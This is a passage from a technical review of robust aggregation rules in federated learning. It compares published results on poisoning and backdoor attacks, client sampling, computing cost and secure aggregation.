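Averaging did as well as FedTether under the stealthy attack, which suggests that the attack was weak. Under random noise, Multi-Krum probably averaged just the seven honest clients, and reached 72.6 per cent. Compared with that, the stealthy attackers' updates lowered averaging's score by only four or five points, about the size of the variation between runs. If the attack hardly hurt averaging, the other rules may have scored lower mostly because they discarded honest data.

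Al-Masri doesn't tabulate scores without attackers, which would help to show how much the median and Multi-Krum lower scores by themselves. The results with more attackers suggest that this effect is only part of the explanation. When a fourth client turned malicious, the median's score fell from 49.2 to 31.8 per cent and Multi-Krum's from 38.7 to 14.8 per cent. FedTether, which performed almost the same as averaging throughout, fell less, from 68.5 to 56.6 per cent.

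Multi-Krum's collapse makes sense if its selection rule scores stealthy attackers as typical clients. If it keeps the usual n − f updates, it keeps seven when there are three attackers. If all three attackers are among those seven, they make up 43 per cent of the average, compared with 30 per cent if every update were averaged. With four attackers it keeps six updates, of which two-thirds could be malicious. Multi-Krum did this badly even though Al-Masri gave it the true number of attackers, which FedTether didn't need.

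The median's 71.3 per cent under noise is a poor substitute for its missing score without attackers. The three noisy values fall randomly above or below the honest ones, so the median is the average of two neighbouring honest values, which can rank anywhere from second to sixth out of seven. Over many coordinates, this variation in rank brings the median closer to the honest mean, as adding noise to the honest gradients does.

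### Why the trimmed mean collapsed under noise

Al-Masri attributes the trimmed mean's 9.6 per cent under noise to its symmetric trimming, but the median also trims symmetrically and reached 71.3 per cent. With ten values, the median is a trimmed mean that removes four from each end. Removing three from each end would also have excluded all three noisy values whenever they were extreme.

More likely, the server removed too few values. Al-Masri doesn't state the trimming fraction. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues used the same software framework, Flower, in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), and kept what they describe as the default fraction of 0.2, the same default given in *FedGreed* (2025). With ten clients, this removes two values from each end. Three noisy values would all fall at the same end in a quarter of coordinates,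 and one would stay in the average.

If this explanation is right, the column shows how badly the trimmed mean can fail when f is set too low, not how well it performs when the server knows f. The breakdown point predicts such a failure, and one also occurred in the earlier tests with 16 clients.

### Other datasets and more clients

Al-Masri repeated the stealthy attack on two other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, averaging reached 35.5 per cent, FedTether 35.3, the trimmed mean 28.8, the median 23.4 and Multi-Krum 20.2. On MNIST, every rule exceeded 97 per cent except Multi-Krum, which reached 85.4 per cent, so tests on an easy dataset can miss large differences between rules.

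In another test on CIFAR-10, the server sampled 20 of 50 clients each round, and 15 of the 50 were malicious. Averaging reached 61.2 per cent, FedTether 60.1 per cent, the trimmed mean 51.0 per cent and the median 44.4 per cent. Multi-Krum reached 22.5 per cent and varied greatly between runs. The number of attackers sampled varied from round to round, which may have made f harder to set.

None of these attackers adapted to the defence. In the stealthy attack, each malicious client acted alone and could not see other clients' updates, so the attack was much weaker than the attacks assumed in the worst-case proofs.

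### What the rules cost when nobody attacks

Kritharakis and colleagues report accuracy without attackers, with CIFAR-10 divided evenly and at random among ten clients. Averaging reached 67.3 per cent, Multi-Krum 66.6 per cent, and the median and trimmed mean 66.4 per cent each. Only Krum was much less accurate, at 60.3 per cent.

When clients have different data, the choice of rule matters far more. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and sampled ten of 100 clients each round. Two attackers took part in the attacks shown here. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged over all rounds, so a rule that learns slowly scores lower even if it eventually catches up.

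| Rule | No attack | Wrong labels | Stealthy | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 57.1% | 56.4% | 39.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 55.8% | 51.8% | 45.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 50.4% | 50.8% | 51.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0% | 47.7% | 45.4% | 35.7% |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 39.0% | 48.7% | 49.7% |
| Bulyan | 39.0% | 37.3% | 41.5% | 40.8% |
| Krum | 26.8% | 27.3% | 26.4% | 26.4% |

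Even without an attack, the best and worst rules are 31 points apart. Krum scores about 27 per cent in every column, so the rule itself, rather than the attacks, explains its low score. The median is about ten points below the geometric median and seven below the trimmed mean.

These gaps support the suspicion about FedTether's stealthy column. In both experiments, the geometric median scored slightly higher than the trimmed mean, which scored well above the coordinate-wise median. Tripathi and colleagues found the same order without any attackers, so it can occur without an attack. Multi-Krum, however, scored well below the median in Al-Masri's stealthy test but above it here.

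Small differences in the table are probably unreliable, because SpectralKrum scored five points higher under the adaptive attack than without an attack, and an attack should not improve a model. The experiment also has no results for averaging (FedAvg), so it doesn't show how much any of the rules lost by comparison.

### Attackers who adapt

SpectralKrum stores recent aggregates and uses them to estimate the main directions in which the model has been moving. It compares the clients' updates along those directions and checks for updates that extend too far outside them. The adaptive attackers exploit this by keeping their malicious changes within those directions.

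This attack reduced the geometric median's score by 18 points, the coordinate-wise median's by 12 and the trimmed mean's by 10, while Multi-Krum lost less than one point. The attack was most effective against rules it wasn't designed to defeat. Multi-Krum's small loss is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack wasn't designed to defeat it either.

Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who tracked the server's estimates in real time might do more damage. An adaptive attack is usually tailored to one defence, so a fair comparison would need a different attack for each defence.

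In *FedStrategist*, Haque, Kamal and Hossain (2025) also tested a stealthier attacker, whose updates had the same average length as the honest ones, so a test of length alone couldn't detect them. Their server switches among averaging, the median and Krum from round to round, depending on how the updates differ in length and direction. They conclude that no fixed rule is best in all conditions.

### Half the clients malicious

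Kritharakis and colleagues made five of their ten clients malicious from the fifteenth round onwards, which is enough to break the median. With median aggregation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 33.2 per cent under wrong labels, 14.2 per cent under noise and 2.3 per cent under reversed updates. Averaging and the trimmed mean did about as badly.

Krum and Multi-Krum withstood all three attacks on CIFAR-10, with accuracy of about 60 and 65 per cent, although there were only 10 clients and Krum's proof requires at least 13 to tolerate five attackers. With n = 10 and f = 5, Krum scores each update by its distance to its three nearest neighbours. Every client, honest or malicious, has four others in its own group, so Krum tends to choose from whichever group is more tightly clustered.

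Krum favours updates that closely resemble one another, and these don't always come from honest clients. On MNIST, when the malicious clients trained on wrong labels, accuracy fell to 48.7 per cent with Krum and 49.8 per cent with Multi-Krum, and swung sharply from round to round. Kritharakis and colleagues attribute this to malicious updates that resembled one another more than the honest updates did. Krum's good results on CIFAR-10 therefore don't mean that it can generally tolerate half the clients being malicious.

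### Backdoors

A model with a backdoor can still be accurate on ordinary images. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, tested backdoors with 20 clients. On CIFAR-10, every rule reached 91 or 92 per cent accuracy on ordinary images, including those whose models almost always responded to the trigger. The next table shows the backdoor's success rate and, from separate runs, accuracy when malicious clients reversed their updates. The Dirichlet parameter was 0.5.

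| Rule | Backdoor success, 20% malicious | Backdoor success, 40% malicious | Accuracy with reversed updates, 20% malicious | Accuracy with reversed updates, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 99% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Trimmed mean | 98% | 100% | 84% | 64% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 47% | 100% | 85% | 64% |
| Geometric median | 15% | 96% | 86% | 78% |
| Multi-Krum | 8% | 8% | 90% | 88% |

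The trimmed mean kept accuracy at 84 per cent when a fifth of clients reversed their updates, but it hardly reduced the backdoor's success. The trimming fraction matched the share of malicious clients, so f was not set too low.

When a fifth of clients are malicious, the robust rules rank in the same order on resistance to backdoors as they do on the limits calculated earlier for how far attackers could shift their output in a large model. The backdoor attackers weren't trying to cause the largest possible shift, so the match may be partly coincidental.

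The dataset also matters. With the same share of malicious clients and the same Dirichlet parameter, the backdoor succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time on MNIST with any of the robust rules. On Fashion-MNIST, it succeeded 35 per cent of the time with the trimmed mean and 12 per cent with the median.

Multi-Krum did best, but it was given the number of clients to keep, and the malicious clients trained on altered images without trying to disguise their updates. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, tested attacks designed to avoid detection. Only one of the ten clients sampled in each round was malicious. When that client concentrated its changes in the layers most important to the backdoor, the backdoor succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time under Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum accepted 57 per cent of the malicious updates and rejected 51 per cent of the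 honest ones, slightly worse than choosing at random. Under the trimmed mean, two other attacks succeeded 86 and 94 per cent of the time.

*PVBRF-ID* reverses the ranking again. In *PVBRF-ID* (2026), clients train a model to detect intrusions into a company's network, and a backdoor makes it classify hostile traffic as normal. The backdoor succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time with the trimmed mean and 40.1 per cent with Multi-Krum. The second figure is an average over ten runs in which the backdoor succeeded either every time or almost never, so it doesn't describe any actual run. (The paper counts five runs of each kind, but an average of 40.1 per cent fits four and six better.)

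There is less evidence on the median. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) counted how often published defences with available code appear in a set of papers on backdoor attacks. The median was not among the four most common, which were Krum, FoolsGold, Bulyan and Multi-Krum.

### A MAD-based defence against backdoors

Subramanian and colleagues' own defence, FedMAST, uses MADs more extensively than FedTether does. It reduces each update to 22 numbers, such as its length, its direction relative to other updates and the share of its change that falls in the final layer. It measures how many scaled MADs each number lies from the round's median and combines the results into several scores. Three of the scores can lead to rejection, and the server normally rejects a client if at least two of these three are too high. For most scores, the threshold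 is three scaled MADs above the median score.

FedMAST kept the success rates of six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 between 0.9 and 2.6 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 94 per cent or higher.

The MAD tests alone missed most updates from an attack that aligns each layer of the malicious update with the direction of honest updates. The three main scores each caught at most 1.8 per cent of these updates, while a fourth score, which adds up small changes over a client's repeated appearances, caught 89 per cent. Without the fourth score, the backdoor succeeded 24 per cent of the time. This agrees with the theoretical result that a rule that ignores earlier rounds can miss a small bias repeated in every round.

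FedMAST also rejected between 4 and 24 per cent of honest updates, depending on the experiment. This is more than a single test at the same cutoff would reject, because FedMAST takes the largest of many deviations and estimates the normal spread from only ten clients. Five of the 100 clients accounted for a third of the rejected honest updates, and the server rejected 69 per cent of what those five sent. When the researchers looked for a cause in one experiment, they found that the clients rejected most often had a fairly typical mix of classes.

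Subramanian and colleagues also designed an attack to evade FedMAST. The attack keeps the changes needed for the backdoor but makes the rest of the update look normal on the features FedMAST measures. The backdoor succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time with averaging or Multi-Krum, 26 per cent with an earlier backdoor defence called FLAME, and 1 per cent with FedMAST, which rejected every malicious update.

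This is stronger evidence than Al-Masri's, because the attacker had adapted to the defence. But the attacker couldn't see the current round's honest updates, the server's thresholds or the server's records of earlier rounds. FedMAST also started with a history of 50 attack-free rounds. In a test without that history, it accepted malicious updates in the first two rounds, when the backdoor's success rate was about 20 per cent, and rejected all of them after that.

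### Which rankings hold across studies

The most consistent result is that averaging fails against large malicious updates. The damage depends more on the size of those updates than on the number of attackers. In Al-Masri's experiment, three of ten clients reversed their updates, and averaging still reached 55 per cent accuracy. The reversed updates roughly cancel three honest ones, so the model still moves in the right direction, at about 40 per cent of its normal speed. In Karakulev and colleagues' experiment, only four of 20 clients were malicious, but their reversed updates were four times the normal size. These could cancel all 16 honest updates, and accuracy stayed at 10 per cent.

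Krum's drawbacks were also consistent across these tests. It learned more slowly than the median in Xie and colleagues' test without attackers, lost seven points with similar data in Kritharakis and colleagues' test, and scored lowest of all the rules in Tripathi and colleagues' test with very different data.

The geometric median was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, the coordinate-wise median in all three CIFAR-10 comparisons that included both rules. It loses this advantage when the corrupted clients differ from one coordinate to another, as in Xie and colleagues' test.

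Whether the trimmed mean or the median performs better depends on the attack and on whether the server knows the number of attackers. When clients have different data and the attack is mild, the trimmed mean usually does better because it discards fewer honest values. If the trimmed mean removes too few values, it can fail completely while the median still works. When Karakulev and colleagues matched the trimming to the number of attackers, the two rules were within about two points of each other against reversed updates on CIFAR-10.

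Multi-Krum's ranking changes the most across the comparisons. It was the best of the standard rules against Karakulev and colleagues' backdoor attack and the worst of the rules in Al-Masri's test of a stealthy attack. It does well when malicious updates are far from honest ones and the server is set to keep the right number of clients. If the malicious updates look typical, Multi-Krum keeps them and may instead discard updates from honest clients with unusual data.

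The evidence for MAD-based rules is encouraging but narrow. FedTether and FedMAST both performed well in tests run by their designers, but both assess whole clients and include additional safeguards. None of these comparisons includes a plain MAD filter applied to each coordinate, or a group of attackers who place their values just inside its cutoff, where the calculations suggest it is weakest.

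## Evidence on real deployments: client numbers, sampling, cost and privacy

In most of the simulations so far, a tenth to half of the clients were malicious and the server had access to every client's update. Real systems may have far fewer attackers, only a few clients, or a server that can't access individual updates.

### Software support and actual use

Federated learning is widely used, for example in Google's keyboard Gboard, Apple's Siri and the drug-discovery project MELLODDY (Kang and Li, 2024, *AsyncFilter*). According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), averaging was the only aggregation rule that applications used in practice. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so they were well placed to know about at least one large system. Public documentation of a running system that uses the median, the trimmed mean, Krum or a MAD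 filter is hard to find.

Software support is easier to document. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 platforms from companies and universities. It lists no defence against poisoning for eleven of them, and lists Krum for the other three, IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower. The comparison is incomplete, since Flower also provides the trimmed mean that Kritharakis and colleagues tested. The fact that a framework includes a rule doesn't show that any operator has switched it on.

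Evidence of real poisoning is just as thin. Both studies assess the risk to deployed systems using simulated attacks. The lack of known incidents is only weak evidence that none has happened. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that if an attack holds a model at 80 per cent accuracy when it could have reached 85, the operator has no benchmark to reveal the difference.

### Phone fleets

Well-known attack papers assume that up to 25 per cent of clients are malicious. That would be 250 million phones for Gboard, which has about a billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for at most 0.1 per cent of clients to be malicious in data poisoning, and at most 0.01 per cent in update poisoning, where the attacker has to break into each device. They based these limits on surveys and discussions with experts, not on counts of compromised phones.

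For Gboard, 0.01 per cent of clients is still 100,000 phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price at about $25 a device, so the hardware alone would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. They argue that anyone with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

They then measured how much damage such small shares could do to plain averaging.

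| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Update poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's figures for a third dataset, of handwritten characters, are inconsistent. The introduction gives losses of 2 points from data poisoning and 10 from update poisoning, while the main text gives about 5 and 2.

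Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that averaging is much more robust than earlier work claimed, because most rounds include no malicious client. But they score each model by its highest accuracy during training, so a model that reached 83 per cent and then collapsed would still score 83. If the server draws 50 clients per round and 0.01 per cent of all clients are malicious, about one round in 200 includes an attacker, and the chance of at least one such round in 1,000 is 99 per cent. With plain averaging, one enormous update is enough to ruin the model. The operator could restore an earlier version, but only after noticing the damage.

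Norm bounding, a simple defence that shortens any update whose length exceeds a threshold before averaging, removes this weakness. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point at the realistic shares of malicious clients. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of clients malicious, accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five points with norm bounding.

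Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the median's accuracy without an attack, but didn't test it under one. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients whose data differed, averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6 per cent accuracy. Multi-Krum reached 86.2 per cent, the median 84.2 and Krum 46.9. The median was therefore 2.4 points less accurate than averaging, a larger drop than data poisoning caused in undefended averaging.

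In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) question which attackers are realistic and attribute much of the confusion in the field to papers that assume very different ones. They propose an intermediate attacker who compromises a few clients, trains a generative model on their data and uses the synthetic data to design stronger updates. The share of compromised phones is then a poor measure of the attacker's strength.

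Chen and colleagues agree that idealised tests overstate the danger, but they consider 1 to 10 per cent of clients a practical range. The low end of that range is a hundred times the 2021 limit for update poisoning. They simulated 100 clients, including slow devices and dropped connections, and the server drew ten clients per round. Under these conditions, several attacks that had looked consistently strong became unstable or visibly harmed the model's ordinary accuracy. The server used plain averaging throughout, so the results don't show whether a robust rule would have helped.

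They understate the risk in one of their arguments. They calculate a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row when the server draws a tenth of the clients, but that is the chance that the server draws one particular client in all five rounds. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that each of five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13 per cent.

Data poisoning also did little harm in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024). Accuracy fell by less than 0.2 per cent when fewer than 5 per cent of clients had entirely poisoned data. With 40 per cent of clients affected, the damage was still minor if each had poisoned only a realistic share of its data, such as a quarter.

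The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more cautious. In the 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, it warns that determined attackers can design their updates to get past robust aggregation rules. It regards clipping and differential privacy as partial remedies that usually reduce accuracy. NIST describes what a capable attacker can do, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues ask how much a very small share of clients can achieve, so its warning is compatible with the results for phone fleets.

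### Unlucky rounds

An aggregation rule has to cope with the clients in the current round, and their malicious share can be much higher than the fleet's. Suppose 20 per cent of a large fleet is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random. The chance of drawing exactly k malicious ones is

C(10, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients out of ten. Adding up the terms from k = 5 to k = 10 gives 3.3 per cent. Five malicious clients out of ten are enough to break the median, so this would happen in about one round in 30. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is 96 per cent.

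The other rules reach their limits sooner.

| Rule, with ten clients in the round | Malicious clients that exceed its limit | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 5 | 3.3% |
| Krum, f = 3 | 4 | 12.1% |
| Trimmed mean, two off each end | 3 | 32.2% |

A server that sets its trimmed mean for the fleet's 20 per cent share of malicious clients would therefore remove too few values in almost a third of rounds. When malicious clients reach Krum's limit, it loses its guarantee but does not necessarily fail, whereas enough extreme values can move the trimmed mean and the median arbitrarily far.

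Larger rounds nearly eliminate the problem for the median. With 20 clients per round, the chance that at least half are malicious is 0.26 per cent, and with 50 it is about two in a million. The risk also falls when fewer clients in the fleet are malicious. If 1 per cent are, about one in 40 million ten-client rounds includes five or more of them.

Some systems can't choose how many clients take part. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* considers devices that connect by satellite and are often out of reach. In its main example, 30 of 200 clients are malicious and each client takes part in a round with the same probability. A round counts as exposed if at least 33 per cent of its participants are malicious. At a participation rate of 2 per cent, or four clients per round on average, more than 21 per cent of rounds are exposed.

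The median tolerates more malicious clients than that threshold allows. With three participants, one malicious client counts as an exposure, even though the median of three values withstands one bad value. Raising the threshold to one half in the same formula lowers the figure to about 10 per cent of rounds, which is still high when only 15 per cent of the fleet's clients are malicious.

The paper also reports a simulation of 300 rounds of training with the median while malicious clients reversed their updates. With about 60 clients per round, the squared error fell below 0.001. With about six, it levelled off near 0.01. Some of this gap probably comes from having fewer clients rather than from the attack, because a median of six honest values has roughly ten times the squared error of a median of 60.

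Skipping every round with fewer than eight clients removed the spikes in the error but slowed training. Training was nearly as fast with updates stored until eight had arrived as it was with every round used, but the stored updates may start from different versions of the model. Kang and Li explain that such delays make honest updates differ even more, which makes it hard to tell a late client from a malicious one using rules designed for simultaneous updates.

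Malicious clients pose a greater threat than under random sampling if they can choose when to take part, because they can concentrate on rounds with few honest clients. They can also raise their average share by being online more often. In the example with 15 per cent of clients malicious, they would make up 26 per cent of the average round if they took part twice as often as honest clients, and half of it if they took part 5.7 times as often.

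### Four and six airlines

In a consortium of companies or hospitals, the same few clients take part in every round. This removes the randomness of client sampling, but leaves too few clients for some rules to work as intended. With four clients, the median and the trimmed mean coincide, and Krum's guarantee doesn't cover even one attacker.

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* tested such a group on data from NASA's engine simulator. Four simulated operators, each with 50 engines, trained a network of 30,018 parameters to predict how many flight cycles an engine had left. Engines at two operators had one type of fault, and engines at the other two had two types. In the attacks below, one or two operators reversed their updates and multiplied them by ten. The table gives the typical prediction error in cycles, averaged over five runs.

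| Operators | Malicious | Averaging | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 84.0 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 16.5 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 84.0 | 19.5 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 37.3 | 20.6 |

With six operators instead of four, a single attacker did much less damage under the three robust rules, but averaging failed just as badly. The trimmed mean failed with two attackers among six because the server removed only a quarter of the values from each end, rounded down to one, so an extreme value could remain. Removing two from each end would have given the median.

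Krum withstood two attackers out of four, well outside its guarantee, but this attack was easy to withstand because each attacker enlarged its own update, which put the two malicious updates far from each other as well as from the honest ones. With n = 4 and f = 1, Krum scores each client by its distance to its single nearest neighbour, so two attackers sending identical updates would each have received the best possible score, zero.

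Krum also had one very bad result that its average doesn't show. With one attacker reversing its updates, the error was near 19 cycles in four of the five runs. In the other it was about 41, because Krum had picked an honest operator whose model worked poorly for the other operators. Without an attack, Krum increased the error by about two cycles.

The study also tested a backdoor that makes the model report a failing engine as healthy. With four operators, one of them malicious, the backdoor succeeded 95 per cent of the time with averaging, 50 per cent with the median and 6 per cent with Krum, and under averaging it hardly changed the error on ordinary data. With six operators, the success rates fell to 46, 12 and 3 per cent. On harder data with six flight conditions, the backdoor succeeded against four operators 93 per cent of the time with the median and 16 per cent with Krum.

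When each operator kept its own final layers, the backdoor still succeeded 63 per cent of the time on average against the honest operators, because it had entered the shared part of the network. Applying Krum to the shared part as well reduced the success rate to 2.8 per cent. The attacker did not adapt to Krum in any of these tests.

### Hospitals

Malkani simulated attacks on real patient data, divided by the hospital or region that collected it. The three datasets cover heart disease (four hospitals), breast-cancer survival (six regions) and skin lesions (six centres). Malkani made each client malicious in turn, then each pair of clients, over 54,214 training runs in total.

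Few robust rules are valid with so few clients. With six clients, Krum and Multi-Krum are valid against one attacker but not two. Bulyan needs at least seven clients to tolerate one attacker. No robust rule has a guarantee when two of four hospitals are attackers.

Without attackers, the unweighted median scored 1.9 points higher than an unweighted average on heart disease, but 2.8 lower on breast cancer and 5.3 lower on skin lesions. Compared with FedAvg, which weights hospitals by their number of records, the median scored lower on all three datasets, by 1.5, 3.4 and 10.5 points respectively.

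The hospitals that lost influence were those whose updates lay furthest from the rest, and they weren't always the small ones. On heart disease, the median gave the smallest hospital, in Switzerland with 30 training patients, about half an equal share of influence. On skin lesions, the largest centre received about half an equal share, while the smallest gained influence. With the geometric median, the smallest centre's accuracy on its own patients rose from 76.6 to 91.3 per cent. On breast cancer, Krum chose the smallest region, Canada, 4.4 times as often as an equal share would imply, and scored 13 points below averaging.

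When the largest skin-lesion centre turned malicious, every rule lost accuracy, partly because more than half of the training data was no longer available. Malkani measured the effect of the missing data by training without the centre, and attributed the remaining change to the attack. The last column is the score without an attack plus both changes. All figures are balanced accuracy, which gives each type of lesion equal weight.

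| Rule | No attack | Change from missing data | Change from attack | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by records | 54.8 | −15.9 | −17.6 | 21.3 |
| Average, unweighted | 49.6 | −10.6 | −8.5 | 30.5 |
| Median, unweighted | 44.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 | 33.0 |
| Median, weighted | 48.9 | −11.4 | −25.1 | 12.4 |
| Trimmed mean, unweighted | 46.5 | −9.1 | −2.3 | 35.1 |
| Multi-Krum, unweighted | 48.0 | −13.5 | +2.0 | 36.5 |
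| Centred clipping, unweighted | 49.4 | −10.4 | −2.9 | 36.1 |

The weighted median was the worst choice because the largest centre alone determines its result. Even without an attack, the other five centres gained almost nothing from taking part. The unweighted median limited the damage from the attack, but its score without an attack was already so low that under attack it was only 2.5 points above an unweighted average. Centred clipping lost almost nothing without an attack and scored higher than the unweighted median under attack.

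The median can also do worse than averaging for individual hospitals. One stealthy attack on heart disease data stayed one standard deviation from the honest mean. It cut accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points under the median, but barely changed it under an unweighted average.

Malkani recommends that the server count hospitals equally when rejecting outlying updates or values, and only then weight the remaining ones by each hospital's number of records. These results come from simple linear models, so the losses may differ in size for deep networks. Shejwalkar and colleagues saw less need for protection in consortia. They argued that contracts and professionally maintained software make update poisoning unlikely, and they found data poisoning completely ineffective there, even against plain averaging. Malkani's results show how much a consortium could lose if a hospital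 did send bad updates.

### Computing cost

A server can find the median or the trimmed mean by sorting n values for each of d parameters, which takes time of order dn log n. Faster methods find a median without a full sort, in time of order dn. A MAD filter on each coordinate needs two medians and an average, so it takes time of the same order. Krum compares every pair of clients across all d parameters, which takes time of order dn².

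The difference in computation is negligible for four hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the largest production rounds at about 5,000 clients, where Krum needs roughly 12.5 million pairwise distances, each computed from d numbers. They argue that both Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean require too much computation at that scale. Their argument is much stronger for Multi-Krum, because the time for a trimmed mean grows only slightly faster than the number of clients.

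Memory may matter more for the median. A server that averages can add each update to a running total and then delete it. To compute an exact median, it needs every client's value for a parameter at once. With 5,000 clients and a million parameters, the updates take up about 20 gigabytes at four bytes per number. With a billion parameters, they would take up about 20 terabytes.

### Secure aggregation

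Updates can reveal information about a client's data, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update. Seven of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues compared list secure aggregation.

A common version hides each update behind random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Suppose three clients want to send 2, 5 and 6. Clients 1 and 2 agree on the random number 40, which client 1 adds and client 2 subtracts. Clients 1 and 3 do the same with 90, and clients 2 and 3 with 17. The server then receives

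2 + 40 + 90 = 132, 5 − 40 + 17 = −18, and 6 − 90 − 17 = −101.

These add up to 13, the correct total, so averaging works as before. But the median of the three numbers is −18 instead of 5. The distances between them are also meaningless, so the server can't run Krum or compute the MAD. It also can't check whether an update is too long, which rules out ordinary norm bounding. Flower and IBM FL list both Krum and secure aggregation, but an operator can't simply turn on both together.

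Cryptography can in principle compute any of these rules on hidden values, but doing so takes a lot of computation. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain why in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*. An ordinary program can stop comparing two numbers at the first digit that differs, but a hidden comparison must always take as long as the slowest case, or its running time would reveal something about the numbers. Sorting requires many such comparisons, and decimal numbers add further overhead.

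This affects the median most. Finding the median of 100 values takes at least 99 comparisons, so a model with a million parameters needs at least 99 million hidden comparisons per round. Krum needs a lot of hidden arithmetic to compute its 4,950 distances, but it then compares only those distances and the scores, so the number of comparisons doesn't grow with the model. This may be why two of the designs that Lesaignoux and colleagues list, BREA and ByzSecAgg, are based on Multi-Krum. SEAR, another design they list, avoids the hidden arithmetic by running the aggregation inside a protected area of the server's processor, so clients have to trust the hardware.

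Lesaignoux and colleagues' own design addresses a different problem, a server that doesn't follow the aggregation rule. The server rejects updates that point in an unusual direction, averages the rest and publishes a proof that it followed the rule. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the updates. They chose to filter by direction because proving the median or Krum for a whole model would take too much computation. Under several attacks, the average loss of accuracy was below 4 per cent, and creating and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale they tested. The server still sees every update, so the design doesn't provide secure aggregation.

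A compromise with less overhead is to apply secure aggregation within groups, so that the server sees only each group's total, and then take the median of the group averages. This is bucketing with added privacy, and it has the same weakness. With 100 clients in ten groups of ten, five malicious clients in different groups can break the median, whereas it would take 50 if the server saw every update. Larger groups hide each client better but reduce the number of attackers the median can tolerate.
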